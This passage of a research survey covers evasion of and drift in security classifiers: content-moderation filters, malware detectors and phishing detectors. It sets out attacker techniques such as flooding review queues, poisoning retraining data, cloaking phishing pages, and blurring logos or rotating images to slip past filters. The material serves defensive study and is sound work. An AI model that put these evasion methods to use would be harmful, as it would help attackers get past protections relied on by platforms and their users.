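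The detector in this example is better than most of those above. A threshold that passes 95% of ordinary inputs, as in Sehwag and colleagues' tests, would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day. Even a perfect test for unfamiliarity would not eliminate false alarms, because honest people also send unusual things. If 1% of honest inputs are unlike the training data, the detector correctly flags them as unfamiliar, but someone still has to establish that they are harmless.

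A second automatic check could reduce the workload. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, but would miss nine more attacks. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because networks tend to make the same errors.

### What happens to flagged inputs

A flag protects the system only if someone acts on it. The operator can block the input, hold it for review, or let it through and review it later. Blocking takes little effort but penalises honest people with unusual inputs, and holding makes them wait. If the operator lets inputs through, an attack may do damage before anyone reviews it.

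An attacker can overwhelm human reviewers by sending harmless inputs that the system will flag. If he sends 10,000 strange pictures to the platform in the example and the detector flags them all, the day's queue grows from 10,089 to 20,089. If the staff can still review only 10,089 and choose them at random, they will find about 45 of that day's 90 flagged attacks instead of all 90. The attacker needs no special skill, because these detectors are best at catching unaltered pictures of unfamiliar things.

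An attacker can also make familiar images look unfamiliar. Stoica and colleagues tested this by running their attack in reverse on CIFAR-10 images. With changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, the ordinary confidence score's AUROC fell to 28%. The best version of their defence kept it at 59%, which would still leave reviewers with many false alarms.

Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation model from Clarifai in a similar way. They took 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and random noise that the model had labelled "safe". By submitting altered versions and watching the confidence scores, they got the model to label every image as each of its four other categories: suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. This took 3,000 queries on average. They did not flood a real review queue, but they point out that an attacker with many fake accounts could upload large numbers of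 such images and make moderators spend time on safe content.

A batch test might help spot a flood if the operator applied it to the review queue. In the example, the attacker's 10,000 pictures make up only 1% of all traffic, a smaller share than any that Rabanser and colleagues tested, but half of the queue. If the test detected the flood, staff could review similar pictures in groups, although an attacker who expected this could hide a harmful picture among the harmless ones.

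## Malware detectors followed over time and into deployment

In the batch tests of the previous section, researchers mostly looked for changes they had made themselves. Malware changes without their involvement, because its authors keep rewriting it. Public archives hold millions of programs with dates attached, and antivirus engines supply the labels. AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps, had collected more than 8.5 million by early 2019, some dating from 2010. A researcher can therefore train a detector on one year's programs and track its errors in later years.

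### Training on the future

Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a detector trained on one member will often detect the others. Researchers commonly test detectors by splitting their collection at random, training on one part and testing on the rest. If the collection spans three years, the training part probably includes a relative of nearly every test program. Some of those relatives appeared after the test program did, so a detector in use when that program appeared could not have trained on them.

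Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this inflates results. They took 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, with malware making up 10%, roughly its share among real apps. They tested two well-known detectors. Drebin fits a linear rule to features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid models which functions call which others. The researchers scored both by $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

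$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| How the researchers chose the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches deployment conditions. The third row shows a subtler mistake, in which researchers get their malware from one archive and their harmless apps from a newer one. If the harmless apps use a function that Android introduced after the malware was written, the detector can separate the two groups by age and learn little about what malware does.

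The share of malware in the test also affects the score. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised it to 90% in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the apps in the correct order. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the same test, but only 0.18 on a test with 10% malware. MaMaDroid's original paper had reported scores of up to 0.99 on data that were 86% malware.

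Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app, the malware and harmless apps in each period must come from the same dates, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. They also summarise a detector's decline in one number, the area under its monthly scores:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(x_k)+f(x_{k+1})}{2},$$

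where $f(x_k)$ is the score in month $k$ and $N$ is the number of months. Over 24 months, Drebin averaged 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a neural network using Drebin's features 0.64. The published scores would have put MaMaDroid first, and a random split made Drebin and the neural network look about equal. In the time-ordered test, Drebin was ahead for the first few months and the neural network after that, so the better choice depends on how soon the owner can retrain.

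Even the time-ordered scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged. These made up about 13% of the archive, and a real detector has to judge them too. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, followed 259,230 apps to the end of 2018 and again found that flawed tests greatly overstate performance. It also covered Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced, so performance may not drop by the same amount outside Android.

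Unfamiliar variants cause errors even when they are not new. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) studied models that sort apps into five classes using a map of which functions call which. These models score above 94% on a standard benchmark, but their accuracy fell by up to 45% on unseen variants of known malware families. The benchmark had stripped out the functions' names and code, and restoring such information improved accuracy on the unseen variants. Tran and colleagues also wanted to build a time-ordered version of the benchmark, but the archive held too few suitable samples.

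### From test machines to real ones

Antivirus software usually checks a program in stages. It first looks for known files and signatures, and may then apply a model that examines the code without running it. If these checks are inconclusive and the user opens the program, a behavioural detector monitors what it does. Researchers normally train such detectors on recordings from a sandbox, a controlled machine that runs known programs and logs actions such as creating files or starting processes. In deployment, the detector classifies recordings from people's own computers.

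*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Maryland, measured how this change of machine affects accuracy. The researchers obtained about a million recordings that an antivirus company had made on customers' Windows computers in over 100 countries during the first half of 2018. These cover about 25,000 harmless programs and 900 malicious ones, all of which had got past the company's earlier checks. For comparison, the researchers collected recordings of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained on programs first seen before April 2018, tested on later ones, and set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate.

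| Trained on | Tested on | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | about 17% |
| Sandbox, with improved training | Real machines | about 22% |
| Real machines | Real machines | about 49% |
| Real machines, with improved training | Real machines | about 52% |

The miss rate of the sandbox-trained detector rose from 5% to 83% as soon as it was used on real machines. Concept drift usually takes months or years to degrade a detector by a comparable amount.

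Part of the drop comes from the programs rather than the machines. A behavioural detector receives only the programs that earlier checks could not classify, and these are harder to classify. When the researchers reweighted the sandbox test to contain the same mix of malware families as the real machines, detection fell from 93% to 63%. Malware that antivirus engines could not assign to any family made up 24% of the malicious programs on real machines but only 5% of those in the sandbox test. Many earlier studies had also discarded programs on which antivirus engines disagreed. Discarding such programs here would have raised the detection rate of the model trained on real machines from 49% to 67%.

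The fall from 63% to 17% comes mostly from differences in the recordings. Each sandbox has its own installed software, which leaves traces that a model can wrongly treat as signs of malware. In one sandbox, a Spotify-related file name appeared in the recordings of 3% of programs, all of them malicious. On real machines, it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. The researchers found over 100 such misleading traces.

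Sandbox recordings are also more uniform than recordings from real machines. On a scale where 0 means identical, recordings of the WannaCry ransomware differed by 0.16 on average within one sandbox, by 0.44 between real machines, and by 0.67 between that sandbox and a real machine. Harmless programs vary too. The launcher for the game Roblox either downloads files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. It never started a game in either sandbox, so a model trained on those recordings gets no examples of the launcher's main function.

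Another false clue comes from the malware itself. Many malicious programs check whether they are running in a sandbox and, if so, stop before doing anything harmful. The resulting recording is very short, so the model learns that short recordings indicate malware. This pattern helps the model in sandbox tests but not on real machines, where short recordings are no more likely than long ones to come from malware.

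The attacker benefits from all this without changing the program to fool the model. Kaya (2023), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, calls this advantage "natural leverage" because it comes from how companies and researchers build these detectors. Sandbox checks are a partial exception, because malware authors add them deliberately. But they do so mainly to hide from analysts, and the damage to the detector's training data is a side effect.

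The 83% miss rate applies only to malware that reaches the last stage of the antivirus product. If the earlier stages catch 95% of malware, as in an example from Kaya and colleagues, a last stage that catches 17% of the rest raises the total to about 96%, and one that catches 49% raises it to about 97.5%. The last stage matters most to a malware author whose program has already passed the others. That program has about a five in six chance of evading the sandbox-trained detector.

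### How far better training data helped

Training on recordings from real machines was by far the most effective remedy, nearly tripling the detection rate. But it requires a large group of users who agree to have their computers monitored, which most researchers lack. Detection was 35% with a quarter of the recordings, 41% with half and 46% with all of them. Kaya and colleagues conclude that more data would probably not close the gap with the sandbox scores. If each doubling of the data kept adding 5 points, reaching 95% would take about ten more doublings, or a thousand times as much data. An antivirus company with far more recordings could still do noticeably better than 49%.

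The other improvements were small. Giving every malware family equal weight lowered the sandbox-trained model's detection rate from 16.7% to 15.9%, perhaps because there were over 600 families, many with unreliable names. Matching the mix of families found on real machines raised it to 20.0%. The researchers then penalised the model for treating two recordings of the same program differently, much as Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml did with rotated copies of an image. If $z$ and $z'$ are the model's internal features for the two recordings, training minimises

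$$\text{average loss}-\alpha\cdot\text{average}\,\cos(z,z'),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This brought the sandbox-trained model to 21.6%. For the model trained on real machines, the same penalty and softer labels for disputed programs together raised detection from 49.5% to 51.8%.

These gains are hard to distinguish from chance because the test included only about 400 malicious programs. The researchers also chose their model settings using the test data, which tends to make results look better than they would in use. Their recordings come from one company's customers in 2018, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But the drop is far too large to be due to these problems.

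### Why drift raises misses more than false alarms

As a detector ages, malware usually moves away from the training data faster than harmless software does. Harmless programs change as developers adopt new operating system functions, but those developers have no reason to disguise their programs. Malware authors have to keep changing theirs because antivirus companies write signatures for the malware they find.

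A simple model shows how this affects the two error rates. Suppose harmless programs' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector flags everything above 2.33, for a false-positive rate of 1%. If malware scores have mean 4 and the same spread, the miss rate is about 5%. If the malware then changes so that its mean score drops to 3 and then to 2, while harmless programs stay the same, the miss rate rises to 25% and then to 63%. The false-positive rate stays at 1%, so an operator who watches only for complaints about false alarms would not notice the change.

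*ADAPT* (2025) found that, on two Android datasets, two different kinds of model were consistently less confident about malware than about harmless apps in the months after training. This is indirect evidence that drift affects malware more, since malware may have been harder to recognise from the start. But earlier work on rejecting drifted programs, which Kaya and colleagues cite, also found that drift over time affected malware much more than harmless software.

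A change of machine is different because it affects both classes. Kaya and colleagues set an out-of-distribution detector to reject 10% of ordinary sandbox recordings, then applied it to recordings from real machines. It rejected 53% of the malicious recordings and 39% of the harmless ones.

### Rejecting doubtful predictions

If a detector can tell which of its predictions are unreliable, it can abstain on those and leave them to an analyst. Transcend, a system from 2017, does this by asking how unusual a program would be as a member of each class. Its later version, Transcendent, needs less computation. Yang, Lie and Papernot, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, describe the calculation:

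1. Choose a measure $a_i(x)$ of how unlike class $i$ the program $x$ is. It can come from the classifier itself, for example from the distance between the program and the decision boundary.
2. For each class, find the share of its $n_i$ training examples that are at least as unusual as $x$. This is the p-value:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{\#\{j\text{ in class }i:\ a_i(x_j)\ge a_i(x)\}}{n_i}.$$

3. The *credibility* of a prediction is the p-value for the predicted class. Its *confidence* is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.
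4. Multiply the two, and reject the prediction if the result is too low.

Suppose the classifier labels an app harmless. If 60% of harmless training apps and 1% of malicious ones are at least as unusual as this app, credibility is 0.60, confidence is 0.99, and their product is 0.59. If the shares are 3% and 1%, the product is 0.03. An ordinary classifier might still give the second app a high probability of being harmless, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and the app resembles malware even less. The p-values don't have to add up to 1, so both can be low when an app fits neither class.

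This works only as well as the measure in step 1. If that measure is distance from the decision boundary, a program far out on the harmless side gets a high p-value even if it resembles no known harmless program. CADE, another drift detector, avoids this by compressing each program into a short list of numbers and measuring its distance from the centre of each class. It flags any program far from every centre as drifted, whichever side of the boundary the program is on.

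In the Maryland study, the out-of-distribution detector's strictest setting rejected 68% of the malware and 46% of the harmless programs on real machines. The detector caught only 26% of the malware it accepted, so about 24% of all the malware passed without any warning. That is much better than 83%, but nearly half of all harmless programs then need a second check. A behavioural detector on a user's computer can't wait for that check, because the program is already running.

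### Retraining when the data change

Rejection leaves the old model in place, so the number of rejected programs grows as drift continues. Eventually the owner has to retrain, either on a fixed schedule or when something indicates that the data have changed. The error rate would be the most direct signal, but measuring it requires correct labels, and antivirus engines can take about a year to settle on a label for a new program. Most automatic triggers therefore use only the programs, without labels.

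Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared three such triggers, one of them based on the MMD test described above. Their own method draws a boundary around most of the data, tracks the ratio of programs outside it to programs inside, and triggers retraining when that ratio changes enough. For example, if 50 of 1,000 programs fall outside, the ratio is 0.05, and if 150 of the next 1,000 do, it rises to 0.18.

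They ran 400 experiments with four kinds of model and 20 combinations of malware families. They never retrained the model in some experiments, retrained it at regular intervals in others, and retrained it only when a trigger fired in the rest. Retraining on a trigger was much more accurate than never retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than retraining on schedule and needed far fewer new models. Their boundary method generally did better than the other two batch tests, but all three, like other batch tests, would probably miss a few copies of a new attack.

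A trigger shows when to retrain but doesn't supply labels for the new programs. In *ADAPT*, the model labels them itself each month, then retrains on the original data plus the new programs it labeled with high confidence. The model may therefore train on its own labeling mistakes. DroidEvolver, an earlier system of this kind, did well at first, but its accuracy collapsed when other researchers tested it with a realistic share of malware.

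Asymmetric drift makes this danger worse. If the model keeps only the labels it assigns with more than 90% confidence, it will accept many new harmless apps and few new malicious ones, because its confidence in malware has fallen. The next model would then learn that new apps are mostly harmless. *ADAPT* therefore uses a separate threshold for each class and adjusts both as the data change. It also trains on altered and blended copies of the examples, partly to keep the model from becoming overconfident. It outperformed other methods of the same type on five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF malware. It still depends on the data changing gradually, since a model can't correctly label a malware family that looks nothing like its training data.

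### Keeping up with drift and resisting evasion

A detector that keeps up with changing malware may still be easy to fool on purpose. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested this on AdvDA, a detector for Windows malware that adapts using many older labelled programs and a few recent ones. Its training minimises

$$L_{\text{old}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{new}}+\lambda_2\,\Omega,$$

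where the first two terms are the classification losses on older and recent programs. $\Omega$ measures how well a second network can tell the two periods apart from the detector's internal features. Keeping $\Omega$ small forces the detector to rely on features that look alike in both periods.

The researchers attacked the detector in two ways over five monthly updates. A white-box attack followed the gradient to change the detector's input features directly. It succeeded every time, but the changed features need not correspond to any program that runs. MalGuise, a black-box attack, produces working malware. It reroutes some of the program's function calls through added code that does nothing useful, using the detector's score to choose which calls. Its 13% success rate is more realistic for an outsider, although many real detectors don't reveal a score.

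Further training on attacked examples helped against both attacks, but the choice of which programs to alter depended on the attack. Against the white-box attack, altering both the older and the recent programs reduced its success from 28.6% to as little as 3.2%. Against MalGuise, altering only the recent programs reduced success to 5.1% and barely affected ordinary detection. Altering the older ones too reduced it to 3.2%, but cut ordinary malware detection by 32% to 44% and added roughly 77 times the training computation. Training against one attack did not protect against the other, which fits the earlier results on rotations and pixel perturbations.

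A drift detector makes evasion harder in one respect, because the program has to look both harmless to the classifier and ordinary to the drift detector. Yang and colleagues tested this with attackers who knew a tenth of the training data and built their own copies of the models. The attackers could only add features to a program, since removing anything might break it. Analysts examined the programs the drift detector rated most unusual, 500 in most tests, and blocked any malware among them.

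When CADE was the drift detector, larger changes to the malware helped the attacker only up to a point. Beyond that, CADE flagged more of the altered programs as drifted, and the attacker's overall success fell. Transcendent used distance from the decision boundary, so pushing a program far onto the harmless side got it past both the classifier and Transcendent. Large changes aimed only at fooling the classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than changes designed to make the malware resemble a typical harmless program.

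Retraining gives attackers another way to evade detection. If a team adds the most unusual programs to its training data, an attacker can upload harmless programs that carry a particular pattern, hoping that the next model will learn to associate the pattern with harmless programs. Yang and colleagues found that planting more of these programs sometimes made the attack on CADE, a drift detector, less successful, because the retrained detector placed programs with the pattern farther from ordinary harmless ones.

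### What dated archives leave out

An archive can show that malware changed and that a detector then missed more of it, but it rarely shows why the author made the change. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that authors modify malware to change what it does and to avoid detection. A new version that steals a different kind of password may escape a detector by accident. Malware can also behave differently because the server it depends on has shut down. Even a change meant to avoid detection may have been aimed at signatures or human analysts and affected the learned model only incidentally.

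The dates are also approximate. Researchers don't know when an author finished a program, so they use the file's last-modified date or the date an archive collected it. A program that circulated for a year before anyone submitted it will look newer than it is, which makes it hard to check whether a change in malware followed a detector update. Archives also hold only what somebody noticed and submitted, so the most successful evasions may be missing. Stronger evidence of intent would have to come from outside the archive, such as a log of an author submitting successive versions to a detector until one passed.

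## Evasion observed on online platforms, and what practitioners report

The intent to evade a filter is easier to infer from an altered advertisement than from a new version of malware. Someone who blurs a pornographic picture before adding a contact address makes it less appealing to customers, and probably does so to get it past a filter. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched for such pictures on two Chinese platforms that ban sexual images, the discussion forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. They downloaded 4,042,698 images between March and August 2018 and found 4,353 altered sexual advertisements, or about one in 930.

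### Finding images that filters miss

An ordinary filter would have overlooked many of the images the researchers wanted. Their program, Malèna, instead relies on two things that an advertiser can't remove: a way for customers to get in touch, and enough visible nudity to attract them. It works in four steps:

1. Look for text or a QR code, and discard any image that has neither.
2. Find each person in the image and trace the person's outline.
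3. Run a classifier on each person separately, with the outline as an extra input, so that alterations elsewhere in the picture have less effect. The researchers trained this classifier on 85,000 pornographic images and 102,000 others.
4. Submit the flagged images to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keep those that at least one of them misses.

On a test set of 250 altered advertisements and 250 harmless images, Malèna flagged 212 of the advertisements and 21 of the harmless images. This gives a recall of 85% and a precision of 91%, but the precision is this high partly because half of the test images were advertisements. At the same error rate on harmless images, Malèna would have produced over 300,000 false alarms across the whole collection, yet the search returned only 4,353 images. Either the harmless test images were unusually difficult, although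 the researchers say they sampled them at random, or people removed most of the false alarms by hand. The paper calls the advertisements "confirmed" but doesn't explain how anyone confirmed them, so the count may still include some harmless images.

### What the advertisers changed

Yuan and colleagues sorted the alterations into seven kinds. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many advertisers used several kinds in one image, and 816 images had at least three.

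| Kind of change | Share of advertisements (%) |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9 |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8 |
| Rotation | 24.9 |
| Blurring | 19.0 |
| Changed colours | 3.7 |
| Added texture, such as a brick pattern | 3.0 |
| Transparency, often over another picture | 1.0 |

These shares depend heavily on a few advertisers. More than half of the images came from the three largest campaigns, and 1,238 of the 1,325 images in the largest campaign were versions of the same picture. The percentages might have been quite different for other months or forums.

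Rotation is the closest of these changes to the laboratory work on unusual orientations. Yuan and colleagues rotated 250 ordinary pornographic images by several angles and submitted them to Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Some large rotations changed the detectors' scores less than smaller ones did. The researchers suggest that the detectors' training sets may have lacked pictures at the more difficult angles. This is a guess, since they had no access to those training sets, but it fits the laboratory results on data augmentation.

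All seven kinds of change are easy to see, unlike most of the pixel perturbations that researchers study. Advertisers have no reason to hide the changes from customers, who only need to recognise what is for sale and read the contact details. Advertisers can also choose which parts of the picture to leave clear.

The researchers also looked for images with barely visible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check that Malèna could have found such images, they made 200 test images by computing pixel perturbations against Yahoo's model. All 200 fooled it, and Malèna flagged 196. If advertisers had been using this method widely, the search would probably have found some examples. But it considered only images that passed all four detectors, and a perturbation computed against one detector may not fool the other three.

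Some advertisers used the same approach on the contact details. Of 1,430 QR codes in the advertisements, ZBar, a common open-source scanner, could not read 595, but the scanner in the messaging app WeChat could. A platform that checked QR codes with ZBar would have missed these 595 codes, which customers could follow using WeChat.

### How the commercial detectors did

Yahoo's detector caught 39.7% of the advertisements, Baidu's 35.5%, Google's 30.1% and Clarifai's 28.5%. In total, 35.6% of the advertisements got past all four. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, only about 19% would have done so, so a platform that bought a second or third detector would have gained less than the separate rates suggest. Extra views in baggage scanning also helped less than their separate rates suggested.

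These rates are lower than they would be for altered advertisements in general, because Malèna discarded any image that all four detectors caught. Any harmless pictures left in the count would also lower the rates, since a good detector should not flag them.

Baidu's forum also carried advertisements that Baidu's own detector could recognise. The detector flagged 1,546 of the advertisements, and only 958 of all the advertisements came from Weibo, so at least 588 of the flagged ones had appeared on Baidu's forum. The forum may have used a different threshold, or checked pictures only after publication. The researchers' crawler visited new posts continually to download pictures before anyone deleted them.

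Advertisers could reuse a picture that worked. On Tieba, 251 accounts posted one advertisement 4,171 times, the kind of repetition Goodfellow described when arguing against fixed models. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. The paper doesn't report whether filters or user complaints led to the bans.

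The data cover only two Chinese platforms in one year, so they don't establish how common the practice is elsewhere. In a smaller search of 80,000 images on Twitter, the researchers found six altered advertisements, a rate about 14 times lower. They attribute the difference to China's stricter ban on sexual content, which gives advertisers there more reason to disguise their pictures.

### Phishing pages that a working detector doubted

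A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to collect passwords or payment details. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined pages from a detector in use at a security company, which uses deep learning to check whether a page looks like a known brand's. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and left them to human experts.

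The detector only partly missed these 9,000 pages, although later papers often describe them as misses. They got past automatic blocking, but the detector had marked them as doubtful. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains how one such system works. If the detector is highly confident that a page imitates a brand, the system blocks it. Pages with intermediate confidence go into a queue for analysts, and users can still open them in the meantime. If confidence is low, the system treats the page as harmless and it never enters the queue.

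According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. This is the most direct field evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause trouble for a working security classifier. But it doesn't show that phishers chose unfamiliar designs to evade the detector, because phishers who build pages in their own way often produce something new by accident.

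The researchers then looked closely at 100 of the remaining pages, and two of them tried to work out what had confused the detector. The most common answers were:

- the company's name in a different style (25 pages)
- a blurred logo (23)
- cropping (20)
- no company name (16)
- no logo (13)
- a different logo (12)

These tricks require no knowledge of machine learning, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that similar ones have been used for decades. They acknowledge that they can't confirm the attackers' reasons. A blurred logo may be deliberate, or the phisher may have copied a small picture and enlarged it.

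Phishing pages without a logo still evaded visual detectors in 2026. Detectors such as Phishpedia first find a logo on the page and then check whether the web address belongs to that brand, so they have nothing to check when there is no logo. *TraceScope* (2026) reports that existing visual detectors caught between about 0% and 12% of phishing pages that used generic "security update" designs without a logo. The paper's own system, which interacts with the page and considers evidence such as hidden code and where the page loads its files from, caught 56%. The comparison comes from the system's designers.

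### Whether odd-looking pages still deceive people

An altered phishing page has to fool people as well as the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of 18 phishing pages that had evaded automatic blocking, along with two genuine pages, without mentioning phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed "a webpage of a popular brand". The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5.

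Answers to that question may overstate how many people the pages deceived, because someone could agree that a crude copy of Netflix's login page shows Netflix and still not trust it. The researchers also picked the 18 pages by hand and showed the most convincing ones first. Ratings fell later in the survey, especially among participants with more computing experience, but given this order, either growing suspicion or less convincing pages could explain the drop. The researchers did not compare these pages with ordinary phishing pages.

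Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* They recruited 470 people in the United States, told them the study was about phishing, and showed each of them 15 screenshots, seven of them genuine. Half of the participants also saw eight ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four evasive pages from the company's July 2022 collection and four pages that the researchers had altered to fool their own detector.

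| Phishing page | Participants who recognised it (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51 |
| Evasive page found online | 63 |
| Altered in the laboratory, with typing errors | 85 |
| Altered in the laboratory, three other ways | 50–56 |

The three other alterations were extra images at the bottom of the page, a password field that showed the typed characters, and a new background. None of them made people significantly more suspicious than an unaltered page did, even though the new background changed much of what they saw. Participants who correctly identified an altered page as phishing usually gave a reason other than the alteration. Only 3 of the 89 analysed comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background.

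People were more suspicious of the evasive pages found online, but the alterations may not be the cause. These pages covered only eight of the study's 15 brands, and the unaltered pages came from a different collection, published in 2018. The people who made the evasive pages may also have been careless in ways unrelated to the detector. Participants mentioned the text of these pages more often than the logo, although logo changes were among the most common tricks Apruzzese and colleagues identified.

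A rough calculation shows when odd-looking evasion still pays. Suppose a page gets past the detector with probability $q$ and then deceives a share $d$ of the people who see it, so that its success is proportional to $qd$. An alteration that changes these to $q'$ and $d'$ helps the phisher if

$$\frac{q'}{q}>\frac{d}{d'}.$$

Unaltered phishing pages deceived 49% of participants, and the evasive pages found online deceived 37%. The evasive pages would therefore deceive more people overall if they were at least a third more likely to get past the detector. Pages with typing errors deceived only 15%, so they would have to get through more than three times as often as unaltered pages. When a detector is good, even three times its miss rate is small. The researchers' own detector missed 2% of unaltered phishing pages, so if it missed more than about 6.5% of the pages with typing errors, those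 pages would deceive more people than unaltered ones.

The participants knew they were looking for phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual. They also saw only screenshots, without the web address. These conditions affect recognition rates for all kinds of page, but possibly more for some kinds than others, so the thresholds are approximate.

Draganovic and colleagues found that people familiar with a brand were somewhat easier to deceive, and Ying Yuan and colleagues found the same for people who visited the brand's website more often. A company therefore can't assume that its regular customers will notice the phishing pages that its detector misses.

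### Getting around the whole system

A phisher can also stop the classifier from seeing the harmful page at all. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 1,551 malicious messages received at five companies over ten months. All had passed every automatic check, and the researchers knew of them only because employees had reported them.

Many of the linked pages used cloaking, showing a harmless page to anything that looked like an automated scanner and the phishing page to everyone else. Even a perfect classifier would let the message through, because the page it scanned was harmless. Other messages put the link in a QR code, so the employee opened the page on a personal phone, outside the company's defences. Some phishers registered their web addresses weeks in advance, because security products treat new addresses as suspicious.

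Most of these attacks involved only a few messages. Boulila and colleagues point out that such small campaigns are hard for automatic systems to detect because the systems have little data on them. A small campaign is therefore rare in the training data because of its size, even if its messages are ordinary.

Defenders also use more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer whose message disappears can't easily tell which feature led to its removal. Most laboratory attacks, by contrast, assume that the attacker gets a prompt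 answer from a single model.

An attack also takes the attacker's time, which researchers seldom measure. They usually count queries instead. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last, so an attacker short of time might have preferred the third-placed team's method. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing pages rather than an automatic search.

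### What practitioners expect

Many people who run security systems doubt that the attacks in research papers matter much to them. At a seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess". Siva Kumar and colleagues had found a similar lack of urgency in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Only six of the 28 companies they spoke to, across 11 industries, were ready to assign staff to making their models more robust.

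Such interviews measure companies' priorities, and a company may give a threat low priority because it is rare or because nobody there has noticed it. Ying Yuan and colleagues raise a related objection, that interview studies depend on how well practitioners say they understand these attacks. A team that has never heard of pixel perturbations, for example, is unlikely to report one.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, although working systems combine it with simpler methods. Only three gave any costs in money, and none counted human effort.

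The same researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on their conclusion for systems that detect network intruders. It adds that outsiders normally can't query such a system or see its gradients, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another, which limits what an attacker can change. These are good reasons to expect few gradient attacks on network detectors, but they apply less well to an open model such as Yahoo's image detector, which anyone can download.

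### Attacks that nobody notices

All of this field evidence comes from attacks that someone eventually noticed. Malèna can find an altered advertisement only if it detects both the contact details and a body. Analysts at the phishing company saw only the pages their detector had flagged as doubtful, and Boulila and colleagues saw only emails that an employee had found suspicious. Each method is likely to find clumsy evasion more often than skilful evasion.

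The miss rate of a working system is therefore very hard to measure. Suppose a filter catches 10,000 malicious emails in a month and employees report another 155. The apparent miss rate is 1.5%. But if employees report only one in ten of the malicious emails that reach them, the filter missed 1,550 and the true rate is 13.4%. The filter's records would be the same in both cases.

A company could estimate the number of unnoticed attacks by having analysts read a random sample of delivered mail. The five companies in Boulila and colleagues' study received over 60 million emails a month and delivered 83% of them, so the 1,551 known malicious messages amount to about one in every 320,000 delivered. Even if ten times as many had been delivered, an analyst would have to read about 32,000 emails to find each one. Sampling only messages that the filter almost blocked would take less work, but it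 would again miss the attacks that came nowhere near being blocked.

The absence of observed gradient attacks is limited evidence that attackers don't use them. A successful pixel perturbation leaves an image that looks normal to people and gets a harmless score from the detector, so neither users nor analysts have a reason to report it. Yuan and colleagues' test with 200 perturbed images is the best available check, because it used a separate program that could detect most of the images Yahoo's model missed, but it covered only one kind of content on two platforms in 2018. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work in 2023, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

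## How robustness to unforeseen inputs is measured

Field records leave out the attacks that nobody noticed, so defenders also have to attack their own classifiers. The result depends heavily on the rules of the test, which set what the attacker wants, what he knows about the model and what he may change. Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers should state those rules before they report any figure. They also sort attackers into five classes by which inputs the attackers may send.

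| Class | What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input he is given, with changes nobody could detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An input he is given, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
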